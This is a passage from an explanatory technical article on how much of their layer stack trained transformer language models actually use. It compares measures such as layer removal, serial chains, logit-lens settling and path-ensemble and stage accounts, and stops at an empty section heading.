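# Effective versus nominal depth in trained language models

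## What a layer does and what effective depth can mean

A transformer language model predicts how a text continues by passing it through a fixed stack of layers. The number of layers is the model's nominal depth, written L. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B has 64. Every layer runs on every input, however easy or hard the next word is to predict. Effective depth is how much of that stack a trained model actually uses. It can be less than L because the designer sets the number of layers, but training determines what each one does. Several layers may end up doing much the same job, or making small corrections to an answer that earlier layers have already found.

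The gap between effective and nominal depth matters in practice because a layer that does little takes as much compute to run as one that does a lot. It also affects what a model can work out before it outputs any text. Researchers have measured at least four different things when counting the layers a model "uses", and telling them apart requires some idea of what a layer does.

### Tokens, the residual stream and the two sublayers

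The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. From then on, each position in the text has one running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update and adds it to this vector. After the last layer, the output step, or unembedding, multiplies the vector by a matrix to get one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

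*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. At any depth it is just the sum of the original embedding and all the updates so far. Each layer's update stays there for every later layer to read, unless a layer in between cancels it.

Each layer has two parts, or sublayers. Attention moves information between positions: it reads from the streams of the current and earlier tokens and adds a weighted mixture of what it finds to the stream of the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) then works on each position separately. Nearly all current language models arrange the two in the pre-norm fashion, in which each sublayer normalises its input and adds its output to the stream as it is. With $h_l$ for the stream after layer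 $l$, and $h_0$ for the embedding, layer $l$ computes

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1})), \qquad \hat{h}_l = h_{l-1} + a_l,$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l)), \qquad h_l = \hat{h}_l + m_l.$$

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size, so a sublayer's output depends on the direction of the stream and not on its length. If $f_l$ stands for everything layer $l$ does, including normalisation, the four equations reduce to $h_l = h_{l-1} + f_l(h_{l-1})$, where the update $f_l(h_{l-1})$ equals $a_l + m_l$.

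### Serial and parallel steps

Two layers in a row give

$$h_2 = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2\big(h_0 + f_1(h_0)\big).$$

Everything turns on the last term. The second layer receives the first layer's update as part of its input, but it need not make any use of it. Suppose $f_2$ gives nearly the same output when $f_1(h_0)$ is missing from its input. Then $h_2 \approx h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_0)$, and both layers might as well have run side by side on the embedding. Two layers have run, but they make one serial step, a serial step being a computation that cannot start until an earlier layer's result exists. (Carrying the same expansion through all L layers leads to a picture of the network as many paths of different lengths.)

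Suppose that one layer can do one addition or one multiplication. Computing (3 + 4) × 5 then takes two serial steps, because the multiplication needs the 7 produced by the addition. Extra parallel work can't reduce this to one step. The step count does depend on the assumption about what one layer can do. A layer that had memorised the answer for every triple of single digits, a thousand entries, would get 35 in one step. With three-digit numbers, the table would need around a billion entries, making memorisation impractical.

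A model with $L$ layers can take at most $L$ dependent layer steps before it writes its next token, wherever in the text those steps happen. At layer $l$, attention can read from any earlier position, but it finds the streams there only as layer $l-1$ left them. Each step in a chain of dependent results must therefore happen at least one layer above the previous step. The steps can also happen at successively later positions in the text. For example, the 7 can appear at the position of the "4" in layer 10 and go into a product at the end of the prompt in layer 11 or later. A longer prompt gives the model more to do in parallel but doesn't raise the limit on dependent steps.

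A model can exceed the limit of L layer steps by writing intermediate tokens. If it writes "7", that token enters the bottom of the stack as new input and passes through all L layers. With k intermediate tokens, the chain that ends in the answer can run to (k + 1)L layer steps. However, each token carries only one choice from the vocabulary, whereas the stream carries a whole vector. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) use this argument to define a measure of the length of the longest computation a model can do between points where a person could read what it is doing.

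They also point out that counting layers is a rough way to count steps. An MLP needs the output of the attention sublayer just before it, so one layer contains two sequential steps, and each sublayer breaks down further. They instead count elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and calculate by hand an upper bound of 11,662 sequential operations for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, at its maximum text length. Doubling the text length adds only 20. This bound describes what the architecture permits. The length of the chain that the trained weights carry out has to be determined empirically, and is usually measured in layers.

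### Four senses of effective depth

In the most practical sense, based on removal, effective depth is the number of layers whose absence damages the output. A second sense is the serial chain, the longest sequence of layers, not necessarily adjacent, in which each uses the result of the previous one in the sequence. A third is settling, the layer from which the model's prediction roughly matches its final one.

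The last sense counts distinguishable states. Here the question is how many really different vectors the stream passes through on its way up. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, compare the states after every pair of layers $i$ and $j$ and score their similarity $s_{ij}$ from 0 to 1. Their measure works out as one divided by the average score, with each state's perfect match to itself counted in:

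$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} s_{ij}}.$$

The result is 1 if all the states are alike and L if they have nothing in common. Measured values need a reference point before they can be used to judge whether layers are unused.

A made-up model with six layers shows how much the four can differ. Its prompt is "(3 + 4) × 5 =", and the example uses three perpendicular directions in the stream at the last position. One scores the token "the", one scores the token "35", and one holds the intermediate sum, which the output step ignores. The embedding gives "the" a starting score of 2.5. This resembles a finding by Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, that the top-ranked predictions in early layers are mostly very frequent tokens, which later layers replace as context comes in. Layer 1 adds 3 and 4 and writes the sum into its direction,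 with size 1. Layers 2 to 6 each take the sum, multiply it by 5 and add 1 to the score of "35". Without the sum they add nothing. After layer 6, "35" has a score of 5 and "the" still has 2.5, so the model predicts "35".

Bypassing layer 1 makes "the" win, but bypassing any other single layer leaves "35" ahead, 4 to 2.5. Exactly one layer therefore matters when layers are removed one at a time. When several are removed together, "35" wins only if layer 1 and at least three of the five multiplying layers remain, so four layers are necessary. The longest serial chain is two layers, the addition followed by a multiplication. The prediction settles at layer 4, where "35" first overtakes "the". The formula for distinguishable states gives about 1.15, using the cosine of the angle between two states as the measure of similarity.

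The same six layers have an effective depth of 1, 2, 4 or 1.15 depending on the definition, so a claim about a model's effective depth is incomplete unless it states which definition it uses. All four numbers are correct, but each is easy to misinterpret. Five of the layers together produce the answer, so the low removal count does not mean that they are idle. The answer settles at layer 4 only because the votes come in one by one, not because the calculation takes four steps.

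### Why later updates look small

The size of a layer's update relative to the residual stream is an imperfect measure of how much the layer does. This ratio declines with depth partly because the stream usually grows as layers add their updates to it.

Let every layer write an update of the same length $u$, each at right angles to all the others, so that each one adds something wholly new. Leave the embedding aside. Squared lengths of perpendicular vectors add up, so after $n$ layers the stream has squared length $nu^2$ and length $u\sqrt{n}$. The next update, again of length $u$, has relative size

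$$\frac{u}{u\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The relative size of the next update is 1/2 after 4 layers and 1/8 after 64. The fifth update turns the stream by about 27 degrees and the sixty-fifth by about 7, although by construction both layers contribute the same amount of new content. The smaller relative size doesn't cause an update to be lost, because each update lies in its own direction, which a later layer can pick out and amplify. We should therefore expect relative size to decline even when every layer does distinct work.

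The idealised case assumes that updates are equal in size and perpendicular, which real updates are not. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, note that normalisation gives all sublayer outputs the same expected size at the start of training, which is close to this case. Training could offset the growth of the stream by enlarging the weights of later layers, but most training recipes include weight decay, which penalises large weights. The ratio $1/\sqrt{n}$ falls smoothly from 0.22 at layer 20 to 0.13 at layer 60, so it can explain a gradual decline but not the sharp drop that Csordás and colleagues measured near the middle of the stack in Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

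### Instruments for looking inside

Researchers mostly work with four tools. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's own output step to the stream after a middle layer:

$$\tilde{p}_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. This amounts to pretending that all the remaining layers add nothing. To say how far the early prediction is from the final one, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

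$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

which sums over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as $q$ gives little probability to tokens that $p$ favours.

Deciding when a prediction has settled requires a threshold, and the choice of threshold affects the answer. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, use the layer at which the KL divergence falls below half its maximum, or the layer at which the early and final top-five tokens first overlap by more than 0.3. They also use a criterion that needs no lens, which is the layer at which updates stop opposing what is already in the residual stream and start to reinforce it. For the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B on grade-school maths problems, the KL criterion gives layer 57, the overlap criterion layer 59 and the reinforcement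 criterion layer 46.

The logit lens can make a prediction look late when a middle layer already holds it in a form that the output step cannot decode. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show this in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model, where the logit lens yields nothing interpretable before layer 21. Their remedy, the tuned lens, applies a small correction, $A_l h_l + b_l$, to the stream before applying the logit lens. They train one matrix $A_l$ and one vector $b_l$ per layer to minimize the KL divergence from the model's final output, and leave the model unchanged. On the same prompt, the tuned lens finds sensible predictions well before layer 21. However, it can make a prediction look too early, because a correction trained on the final output may perform some of the later layers' computation. Curth, Lawrence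 and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, therefore keep to the plain logit lens, because they want to know how close the stream already is to a readable answer, not what it would become after more processing.

Layer skipping intervenes on the model, whereas both lenses only observe it. It sets $h_s = h_{s-1}$ for some layer $s$, lets the rest of the model run and records what changes. Changes in the final output correspond to the removal sense of depth, while changes in the updates of later layers come closer to the serial chain. Csordás and colleagues measure both. For the second, they divide the size of the change in a later layer's update by that update's normal size and take the maximum over tokens and prompts, since some late layers may matter only on the rare occasion when a computation needs many layers in sequence. In the six-layer toy, skipping layer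 1 changes every later update by 100 per cent and skipping layer 2 changes none of them, which reveals the chain of two. Results from real models are less clear, and skipping can mislead in two ways. Later layers receive an input unlike anything in training and may fail for that reason alone, or other parts may compensate for the missing layer and hide what it did.

Causal patching is more selective. It copies an internal state from one run of the model into another run on a slightly different prompt. Suppose we run the toy on (3 + 4) × 5 and save the stream at the last position after layer 1. We then run it on (2 + 4) × 5, where the right answer is 30, but replace the stream at that same point with the saved one. The model now answers 35, so the later layers use the sum that layer 1 wrote. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction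 of the copying matters. Copying an intact state into an altered run tests whether that state is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying an altered state into an intact run tests whether the behaviour needs the original state. Parts that duplicate one another fail the second test even when they contribute to the behaviour. For example, if we replace only layer 2's update in the toy's (3 + 4) run with its counterpart from the (2 + 4) run, there is one vote for "30" against four for "35", and the answer stays 35.

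Patching can mislead because it detects only what differs between the two prompts. If both prompts are arithmetic, a layer that recognises them as arithmetic does so in both runs, so patching misses that contribution. Conclusions can also depend on the procedure. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different ways of altering the prompt and of scoring the effect could lead to different conclusions about the same model. They suspect that some alterations push a model into states it would not normally enter.

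## The view that a deep network averages many short paths

When two layers are written out in full, as above, the output is a sum in which one part has passed through a single layer and another part through both. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, extended this expansion to whole networks and concluded that a deep residual network behaves more like a large collection of short chains of computation than like one long chain. They worked on image recognition, where the residual design became standard before transformers adopted it. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, have since made the strongest version of the case for language models, arguing that most layers do roughly the same job and help mainly by averaging out one another's errors. If so, a model could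 benefit from all its layers and still take very few serial steps.

### Counting the paths

An image network of this kind consists of blocks, each of which adds an update to a running vector as a transformer layer does. Suppose for now that the blocks are linear, so that block $i$ simply multiplies the vector by a matrix $A_i$. Three blocks then give

$$h_3 = (1+A_3)(1+A_2)(1+A_1)h_0$$

$$= h_0 + A_1h_0 + A_2h_0 + A_3h_0 + A_2A_1h_0 + A_3A_1h_0 + A_3A_2h_0 + A_3A_2A_1h_0.$$

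Each of the eight terms corresponds to one path from input to output, which at every block either goes through or goes around. With $n$ blocks there are $2^n$ paths. The share of them that go through exactly $k$ blocks is

$$\frac{1}{2^n}\binom{n}{k},$$

which is also the probability of $k$ heads in $n$ tosses of a fair coin. This is the binomial distribution, with mean $n/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n}/2$.

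The main network in the experiments of Veit and colleagues has 110 layers, arranged in 54 blocks of two layers each plus one layer at each end. That makes $2^{54}$ paths, or about 18 quadrillion. Only one goes through all 54 blocks. The average path goes through 27, with a standard deviation of 3.7, and more than 95 per cent go through between 19 and 35. These figures follow from the wiring alone, so they hold for any residual network with 54 blocks, trained or not. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained network depends on its long paths.

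### Deleting and reordering blocks

Deleting one block removes only the paths that go through it, which are half of the total. A network without skip connections has only one path, so any deletion breaks it. Veit and colleagues compared the two cases on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When they deleted any one layer of a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without skip connections, accuracy fell to chance. Deleting a single block of the 110-layer residual network hardly changed accuracy, except at the few blocks that reduce the resolution of the image, where the loss was modest. A 200-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, gave similar results. Depth pruning of language models relies on the same kind of tolerance to deletion.

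With more deletions, the error rate rose smoothly, as it does when members leave a committee that votes. After ten deletions, one path in 1,024 remains and the error rate is about 20 per cent. An intact network of this type gets 6.10 per cent wrong, so the decline is smooth but not small. With twenty deletions, performance drops severely. Deletion also hits long paths hardest. If $d$ of $n$ blocks go, the fraction of paths of length $k$ that survive is

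$$\binom{n-d}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Deleting ten of the 54 blocks leaves 34 per cent of the five-block paths, 8 per cent of the eleven-block paths and 0.04 per cent of the 27-block paths intact. A network that got most of its accuracy from paths of average length should therefore have failed well before the tenth deletion.

In another test, they swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, so that some late operations ran before early ones. The error rate again rose smoothly with the amount of disorder. If each block needed the exact result of the one before it, even a few swaps should have destroyed the network's accuracy.

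### Which paths carry the training signal

Training adjusts weights using the gradient, which measures how the loss (the model's error score) responds to small changes. The gradient travels backwards through the network along the same paths. Veit and colleagues sampled paths of each length 1,000 times in a trained 54-block network and measured how much gradient reached the input. This amount shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path.

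If each block on a path multiplies the gradient by a factor $g$, the total contribution from paths of length $k$ in a network of $n$ blocks is proportional to $\binom{n}{k}g^k$. This peaks near $k = n\,g/(1+g)$, which is half the depth when $g = 1$ but only about 11 blocks out of 54 when $g = 1/4$. In measurements on the 54-block network, nearly all the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45 per cent of all paths.

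They then trained a new network in which each batch of images passed through a random 23 of the 54 blocks, so the paths averaged 11.5 blocks and none was longer than 23. The error rate was 5.96 per cent, against 6.10 for the full network, which was not a statistically significant difference. Long paths are therefore unnecessary for training this network on this task. The experiment doesn't measure how much long paths contribute to the finished network's predictions.

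Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, argue that longer paths gain influence as training proceeds. In their mathematical model, the most influential paths have a length equal to a fraction $\beta/(1+\beta)$ of the network's depth, where $\beta$ grows with the overall scale of the weights. With a common way of setting the initial weights, $\beta$ starts out equal to the probability that a unit is active. If that probability is one half, the most influential length starts at a third of the depth, and it moves to two thirds if $\beta$ later rises to 2. They also show that $\beta$ should rise because, once the short paths can do little more to reduce the loss, the gradient from the longer paths dominates and increases the scale of the weights.

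They inferred the greater depth indirectly, from scale factors that increased while a ten-layer network learned to tell 50 artificial clusters of data apart. Their model also assumes that each unit is active or inactive independently at random and that many weights are duplicates, which is not true of real networks. When Veit and colleagues measured gradients in a network that had finished training, short paths still supplied most of the gradient.

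Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, tested the ensemble idea by putting several functions side by side in each block, which adds paths without adding depth. They kept the number of weights about the same. A 30-layer network with four functions per block reached a median error of 5.89 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 6.02 for an ordinary 110-layer network. A 20-layer version matched an ordinary 68-layer network. But an 8-layer version had an error of 9.28 per cent, against 7.75 for an ordinary 24-layer network. Breadth can replace a lot of depth in this task, as long as some minimum depth remains.

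### How far the ensemble comparison holds

In statistics, an ensemble is a set of separately trained models whose predictions are combined so that their errors partly cancel. The $2^{54}$ paths of a 54-block residual network are all built from the same blocks, so they are not separate models, and a fault in one block affects half of them. Littwin and Wolf themselves note that these dependencies rule out a real ensemble.

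The sum over paths is also exact only if the blocks are linear. Real blocks are nonlinear, so $f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0))$ doesn't in general equal $f_2(h_0) + f_2(f_1(h_0))$. Consider a block that responds only when its input exceeds 10. If $h_0$ and $f_1(h_0)$ are both 6, neither triggers the block alone, but their sum of 12 does, and no single path accounts for that response.

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, work out what replaces the sum when blocks are non-linear. They multiply every block's output by a factor $\lambda$ and expand the result in powers of $\lambda$:

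$$h_n = h_0 + \lambda\sum_i F_i(h_0) + \lambda^2\sum_{i<j}F'_j(h_0)\,F_i(h_0) + \dots$$

The first sum contains what each block would add if all the blocks worked in parallel, directly on the original input. Each term in the double sum is the difference that one block's output makes to a later block's output. The derivative $F'_j$ measures how block $j$'s output responds to a small change in its input. Plain composition, $F_j(F_i(h_0))$, doesn't appear.

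This formula helps clarify effective depth because it shows that a network can rely only on short paths and still compose its layers. In the six-layer arithmetic toy example above, the multiplying layers add nothing without the intermediate sum, so their parallel terms are all zero. The whole score for "35" comes from five pair terms, each linking layer 1 to one multiplier. The answer therefore depends entirely on a serial step, even though no contributing path is longer than two layers.

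Dherin and Munn also use the formula to explain why very deep networks are hard to train without normalisation. There are roughly $n^k/k!$ terms of order $k$, so the output can grow uncontrollably as blocks are added. Setting $\lambda = 1/n$ prevents this, and a network of 1,000 blocks without normalisation then reached 81.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. With $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$, which gives the higher-order terms more weight, the same network reached 86.8 per cent. They suggest that $1/n$ may suppress those terms too much, which would mean that interactions between blocks help even in image classification. The expansion is a good approximation only when the updates are small, and they leave transformers to future work.

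### Refinement as a rival explanation

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, accept the deletion and reordering results but object that the ensemble view doesn't explain why a block should still work after its predecessor is removed, when its input is unlike any it received in training. They propose that successive blocks all estimate the same features, with the first block making a rough estimate and the later ones improving it. Since the vector represents the same features before and after each block, the next block can still work when one is missing or misplaced. The network moves on to a new kind of feature only at the few points where it changes the size of its vectors. The stretch between two such points is called a stage.

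Let $a^k$ be the value of a feature after block $k$, and $A$ the value on which the stage converges. Then $a^k - A$ should average zero over many images, and its spread should shrink from block to block. Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer network. The average error stayed near zero in the first three stages, but the fourth stage seemed to underestimate its features. The spread shrank within each stage. This shrinking is weaker evidence if the stage's last output is used as $A$, because even a random walk gets closer to its own end point.

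Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, give refinement a more precise meaning. When a block's update $F(h)$ is small, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes by about

$$\mathcal{L}(h + F(h)) - \mathcal{L}(h) \approx F(h)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}.$$

Training lowers the loss, so it should favour updates that point against the gradient. In four types of residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the updates of all blocks pointed this way on average, most clearly in the later blocks. In two of the designs, the first block changed the vector by up to twice the vector's own length, and deleting that block was catastrophic. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks tend to build new representations, while later ones mostly refine them. In the last five blocks of a 110-layer network, overall accuracy barely changed from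 block to block, but the blocks corrected the predictions for many borderline images. An image counted as borderline if a shift of less than 10 per cent in probability would flip the answer.

Deletion experiments can't distinguish averaging from refinement, because removing one block makes the result only slightly worse in either case. But the two imply serial chains of very different lengths. Blocks that average could all run in parallel, whereas a block that refines needs the current estimate as its input, so fifty small corrections may form a chain of fifty steps.

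### Three regimes in language models

Liu and colleagues apply these ideas to language models by distinguishing three ways of using layers. In compositional assembly, each layer builds more abstract features from the ones below, perhaps from syntax to meaning to reasoning. In procedural assembly, each layer moves the stream one step along a smooth path from input to output, much as a simulation computes a planet's orbit in small time steps. This is a continuous version of refinement. In ensemble averaging, many layers approximate the same transformation, each with its own error, and the errors partly cancel in the sum.

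They first looked for signs of composition. If layers stood for levels of abstraction, easy tokens should stop changing at earlier layers than hard ones. They measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream, using about two million tokens of web text and Pythia-410m, a 24-layer model from an open family made for research. The first and last layers turn the stream by nearly 90 degrees, and the layers in between turn it by much less. They then compared each token with two templates. In the first, every middle layer turns the stream by 0.45 radians, or about 26 degrees. In the second, the turning stops after the first few layers. 99.6 per cent of tokens resemble the first template. The remaining 0.4 per cent stop early, and those they inspected were the first tokens of documents, so ease of prediction doesn't seem to be the reason. Other Pythia sizes and the Qwen2.5 models behave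 similarly. Meta's OPT models fit less well, because their last layer does not turn the stream by a large angle on average.

Across the Pythia models, the average angle per middle layer falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of layers. This is faster than the growth of the stream would produce by itself. With equal, perpendicular updates, as in the idealised case above, the average angle would fall as $1/\sqrt{L}$, so doubling the layers would reduce it by about 30 per cent. In Pythia, doubling the layers roughly halves it. A deeper model thus divides a similar total amount of turning into smaller portions, where composition would lead us to expect familiar early layers with new kinds of processing on top. (The Pythia models differ in width as well as depth, so depth may not be the only cause.)

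An even distribution of turning is limited evidence against composition, because the angle measures how far the stream moves but not what a layer had to read in order to move it. In the arithmetic toy, the multiplying layers all write updates of equal size and none stops early, yet every one depends on layer 1. Composition might also occur on only a few tokens, in which case an average over web text would hide it, whereas the maximum over tokens that Csordás and colleagues used would not.

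### What averaging predicts about the loss

The second half of the case rests on how the loss depends on depth. Suppose the layers together have to make a change $\Delta$ to the stream, and each of $L$ layers contributes $\frac{1}{L}(\Delta + \varepsilon_l)$, where $\varepsilon_l$ is that layer's own error. Their sum is

$$\Delta + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\varepsilon_l.$$

If the errors are independent, average zero and have mean squared size $\sigma^2$, the sum of $L$ of them has mean squared size $L\sigma^2$, and their average has mean squared size $\sigma^2/L$. The typical error in the final state therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt{L}$. The loss grows with the square of the error near its minimum, so the part of the loss due to limited depth should be about $c/L$ for some constant $c$.

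On this account, doubling the number of layers halves that part of the loss and leaves the rest unchanged. Going from 32 layers to 64 reduces the loss by $c/64$. The next doubling adds 64 layers and reduces it by only $c/128$, so each added layer helps about a quarter as much as in the previous doubling. All the layers do useful work, but they improve accuracy rather than allow longer computations, and removing one would do little harm.

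To see whether real losses behave like this, Liu and colleagues fitted the formula

$$\text{loss} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + L_0,$$

in which $m$ is the width of the model (the length of its vectors), $D$ is the amount of training text and $L_0$ is the loss that no model could avoid. The data are losses reconstructed from Chinchilla, a 2022 project in which DeepMind trained many language models of different sizes to see how loss depends on model size and data. After leaving out the 40 points with the highest loss, they had 203. The depth exponent came out at 1.2 ± 0.3 and the width exponent at 0.98 ± 0.08, and the fitted losses were off by 0.4 per cent on average. When they counted $L - 2$ layers, to exclude the first and the last, the depth exponent was 1.1 ± 0.2.

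The fit is close, but the depth term is its least certain part. The formula has seven free parameters, and depth and width increase together in the Chinchilla models, with depth growing roughly as width to the power 0.67, so it is hard to tell which is responsible for an improvement. The formula predicts held-out points about as well, but this doesn't help separate the two, because those points have the same mixture of depth and width. The size of the uncertainty is also unclear. When Liu and colleagues repeated the fit on 200 random resamples of the same data, the depth exponent averaged 1.01 with a spread of only 0.02, which is hard to reconcile with 1.2 ± 0.3.

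If both exponents are 1, the best use of a given number of parameters is to increase width and depth in proportion. The parameter count, $m^2L$ up to a constant, then grows as the cube of the depth, so halving both terms takes eight times as many parameters. The loss attributable to model size therefore falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the parameter count. This exponent of 1/3 is close to the 0.34 in the original Chinchilla analysis, but the match is weaker evidence than it would be with new data, because both numbers come from the same set of models.

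### Telling averaging from smooth steps

A smooth path also makes the loss fall as a power of depth. A layer that takes a straight step of length $1/L$ along a curve misses the curve by about $1/L^2$. If these errors are independent, $L$ of them add up to about $\sqrt{L}/L^2 = L^{-3/2}$, and squaring this total gives a loss proportional to $1/L^3$. Doubling the number of layers would then cut the depth term by a factor of eight, not two.

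Liu and colleagues trained small networks on controlled targets to find out when each exponent appears. A "teacher" network of 128 layers with random weights turns random inputs into output distributions, and "students" of 6 to 48 layers learn to imitate it. Both have residual connections and MLPs but no attention, and they have the same width so that limited width can't cause errors. If all the teacher's layers share the same weights, the residual stream follows a smooth path. Giving each layer its own random weights makes the path jagged, like a random walk, and a shallower student can't copy it step by step. The student can only approximate the overall result, and each of its layers can contribute a rough version of that result.

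They also varied how sharply the teacher's outputs concentrate on a few options. In one version, they gave each student block two MLPs so that it could follow a curve more accurately.

| Teacher | Student | Fitted depth exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth path | Early in training | About 1 |
| Smooth path | After convergence | About 3 |
| Smooth path, sharply peaked outputs | Still improving when training ends | About 1 |
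| Smooth path | Two MLPs per block, late in training | About 4 |
| Jagged path | Ordinary blocks | About 1 |
| Jagged path | Two MLPs per block | About 1 |

The two-MLP result is a good check on the theory, because a better method of taking steps should help only if there is a smooth path to follow. With a jagged teacher, the students also resembled language models internally. Their layers turned the stream by similar angles, the angle shrank in inverse proportion to depth, and neighbouring updates were nearly perpendicular. Liu and colleagues infer from these similarities and the exponent near 1 that most layers of language models are averaging.

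The table shows the main problem with that inference. A student of a smooth teacher also shows an exponent of 1 before it has converged, because each layer then points in a slightly wrong direction and these errors accumulate as they do in averaging. Students with sharply peaked outputs had still not converged when the computing budget ran out. Language models also often have sharply peaked outputs, because many next tokens are nearly certain, and the fitted Chinchilla losses were still falling with more data. Liu and colleagues reply that they are studying the effect of depth after convergence, and that their formula puts the effect of limited training in a separate term. But this assumes that the shortfall from limited training is the same at every depth, which was not true in their own smooth-teacher experiments.

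Liu and colleagues also argue against smooth steps on the grounds that neighbouring updates in language models point in largely unrelated directions, when on a smooth path they should point in similar ones. In the toy networks, however, even students with smooth teachers had updates that were far from parallel, though closer to parallel than those of the other students. Liu and colleagues suggest limited training or symmetries in the network as possible reasons. A wide angle between updates is therefore some evidence against a smooth path, but it doesn't rule one out.

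Wide angles do not clearly favour averaging either. If two updates share a common part of size $s$ and have independent errors of size $e$, the cosine of the angle between them is about $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$. This is close to zero only if the errors are much larger than the common part. Layers that do entirely different jobs could also produce right angles. Similarity measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compare updates over many inputs at once, also provide evidence about whether layers share a job.

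The first and last layers don't fit this pattern. Their large rotations are about the same in shallow and deep Pythia models, which suggests that these layers do fixed jobs that don't expand when the model gets more layers. Liu and colleagues explicitly allow that a weaker form of composition could also occur in the middle layers. These layers may fall into a few groups with different functions, with averaging inside each group. A deeper model would then have larger groups but not more of them. Liu and colleagues suggest that using depth more efficiently may take new architectures that encourage layers to build on one another.

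Their illustration uses causal patching on Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should continue with "Seattle". They added noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name so that the model failed, then restored the original stream at one layer and one position at a time. Restoring the stream at the name brought "Seattle" back over a range of earlier layers, and restoring it at "downtown" did so over a range of later layers. Published results for three other models show two similar ranges, each covering about the same share of the layers regardless of the model's depth. If the later layers depend on what the earlier layers retrieved, the computation is a serial chain of at least two steps.

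Within each range, the effect varied irregularly from layer to layer, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of noisy, redundant layers. The evidence for redundancy is weak because it comes from a single prompt, and the smaller Pythia models gave "Seattle" almost no probability to begin with. A restored stream also contains everything the layers up to that point have written, so a wide range shows where the information is available but not how many layers helped to write it.

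## The view that layers work in stages

Liu and colleagues allow that the middle layers may fall into a few groups with different functions. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose what such groups could be. They divide the stack of a language model into four stages:

| Stage | Rough position in the stack | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few layers | Join tokens into words and names |
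| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Work out what the words mean in context |
| Prediction ensembling | From the middle to 85 or 90 per cent of the depth | Turn those features into candidate next tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Last tenth or so | Remove weak candidates and settle the probabilities |

### Deleting and swapping layers

The proposal grew out of an experiment on robustness. Lad and colleagues ran four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, with 12 to 48 layers, on a million tokens of text. They deleted one layer at a time, or swapped it with the next one, without finetuning the model afterwards. The altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy. Accuracy here is how often the altered model's top-ranked token matches the intact model's, so it measures agreement rather than correctness.

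That range must leave out the first layer, because deleting or swapping it ruined the predictions of all eight models, spreading them thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Belrose and colleagues had earlier found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, which puts each token into the form the rest of the network uses.

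Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. The two-layer expansion shows why. For small updates, the normal order and the swapped order give approximately

$$h + f_1 + f_2 + f_2'f_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad h + f_1 + f_2 + f_1'f_2,$$

with every function evaluated at $h$. The swap keeps what each layer contributes by itself and changes only the interaction term, whereas deleting layer 1 removes both $f_1$ and $f_2'f_1$. The mild effect of swaps therefore suggests that neighbouring middle layers depend little on each other's results.

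A model's tolerance for swapping neighbouring layers doesn't show that those layers are independent of layers further away. In the six-layer arithmetic toy, "35" loses one vote when layers 1 and 2 are swapped, because layer 2 now runs before the sum exists, but it still wins by 4 to 2.5. No swap of neighbouring layers changes the toy's answer, even though the answer depends entirely on a serial step.

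### Joining tokens and working out meaning

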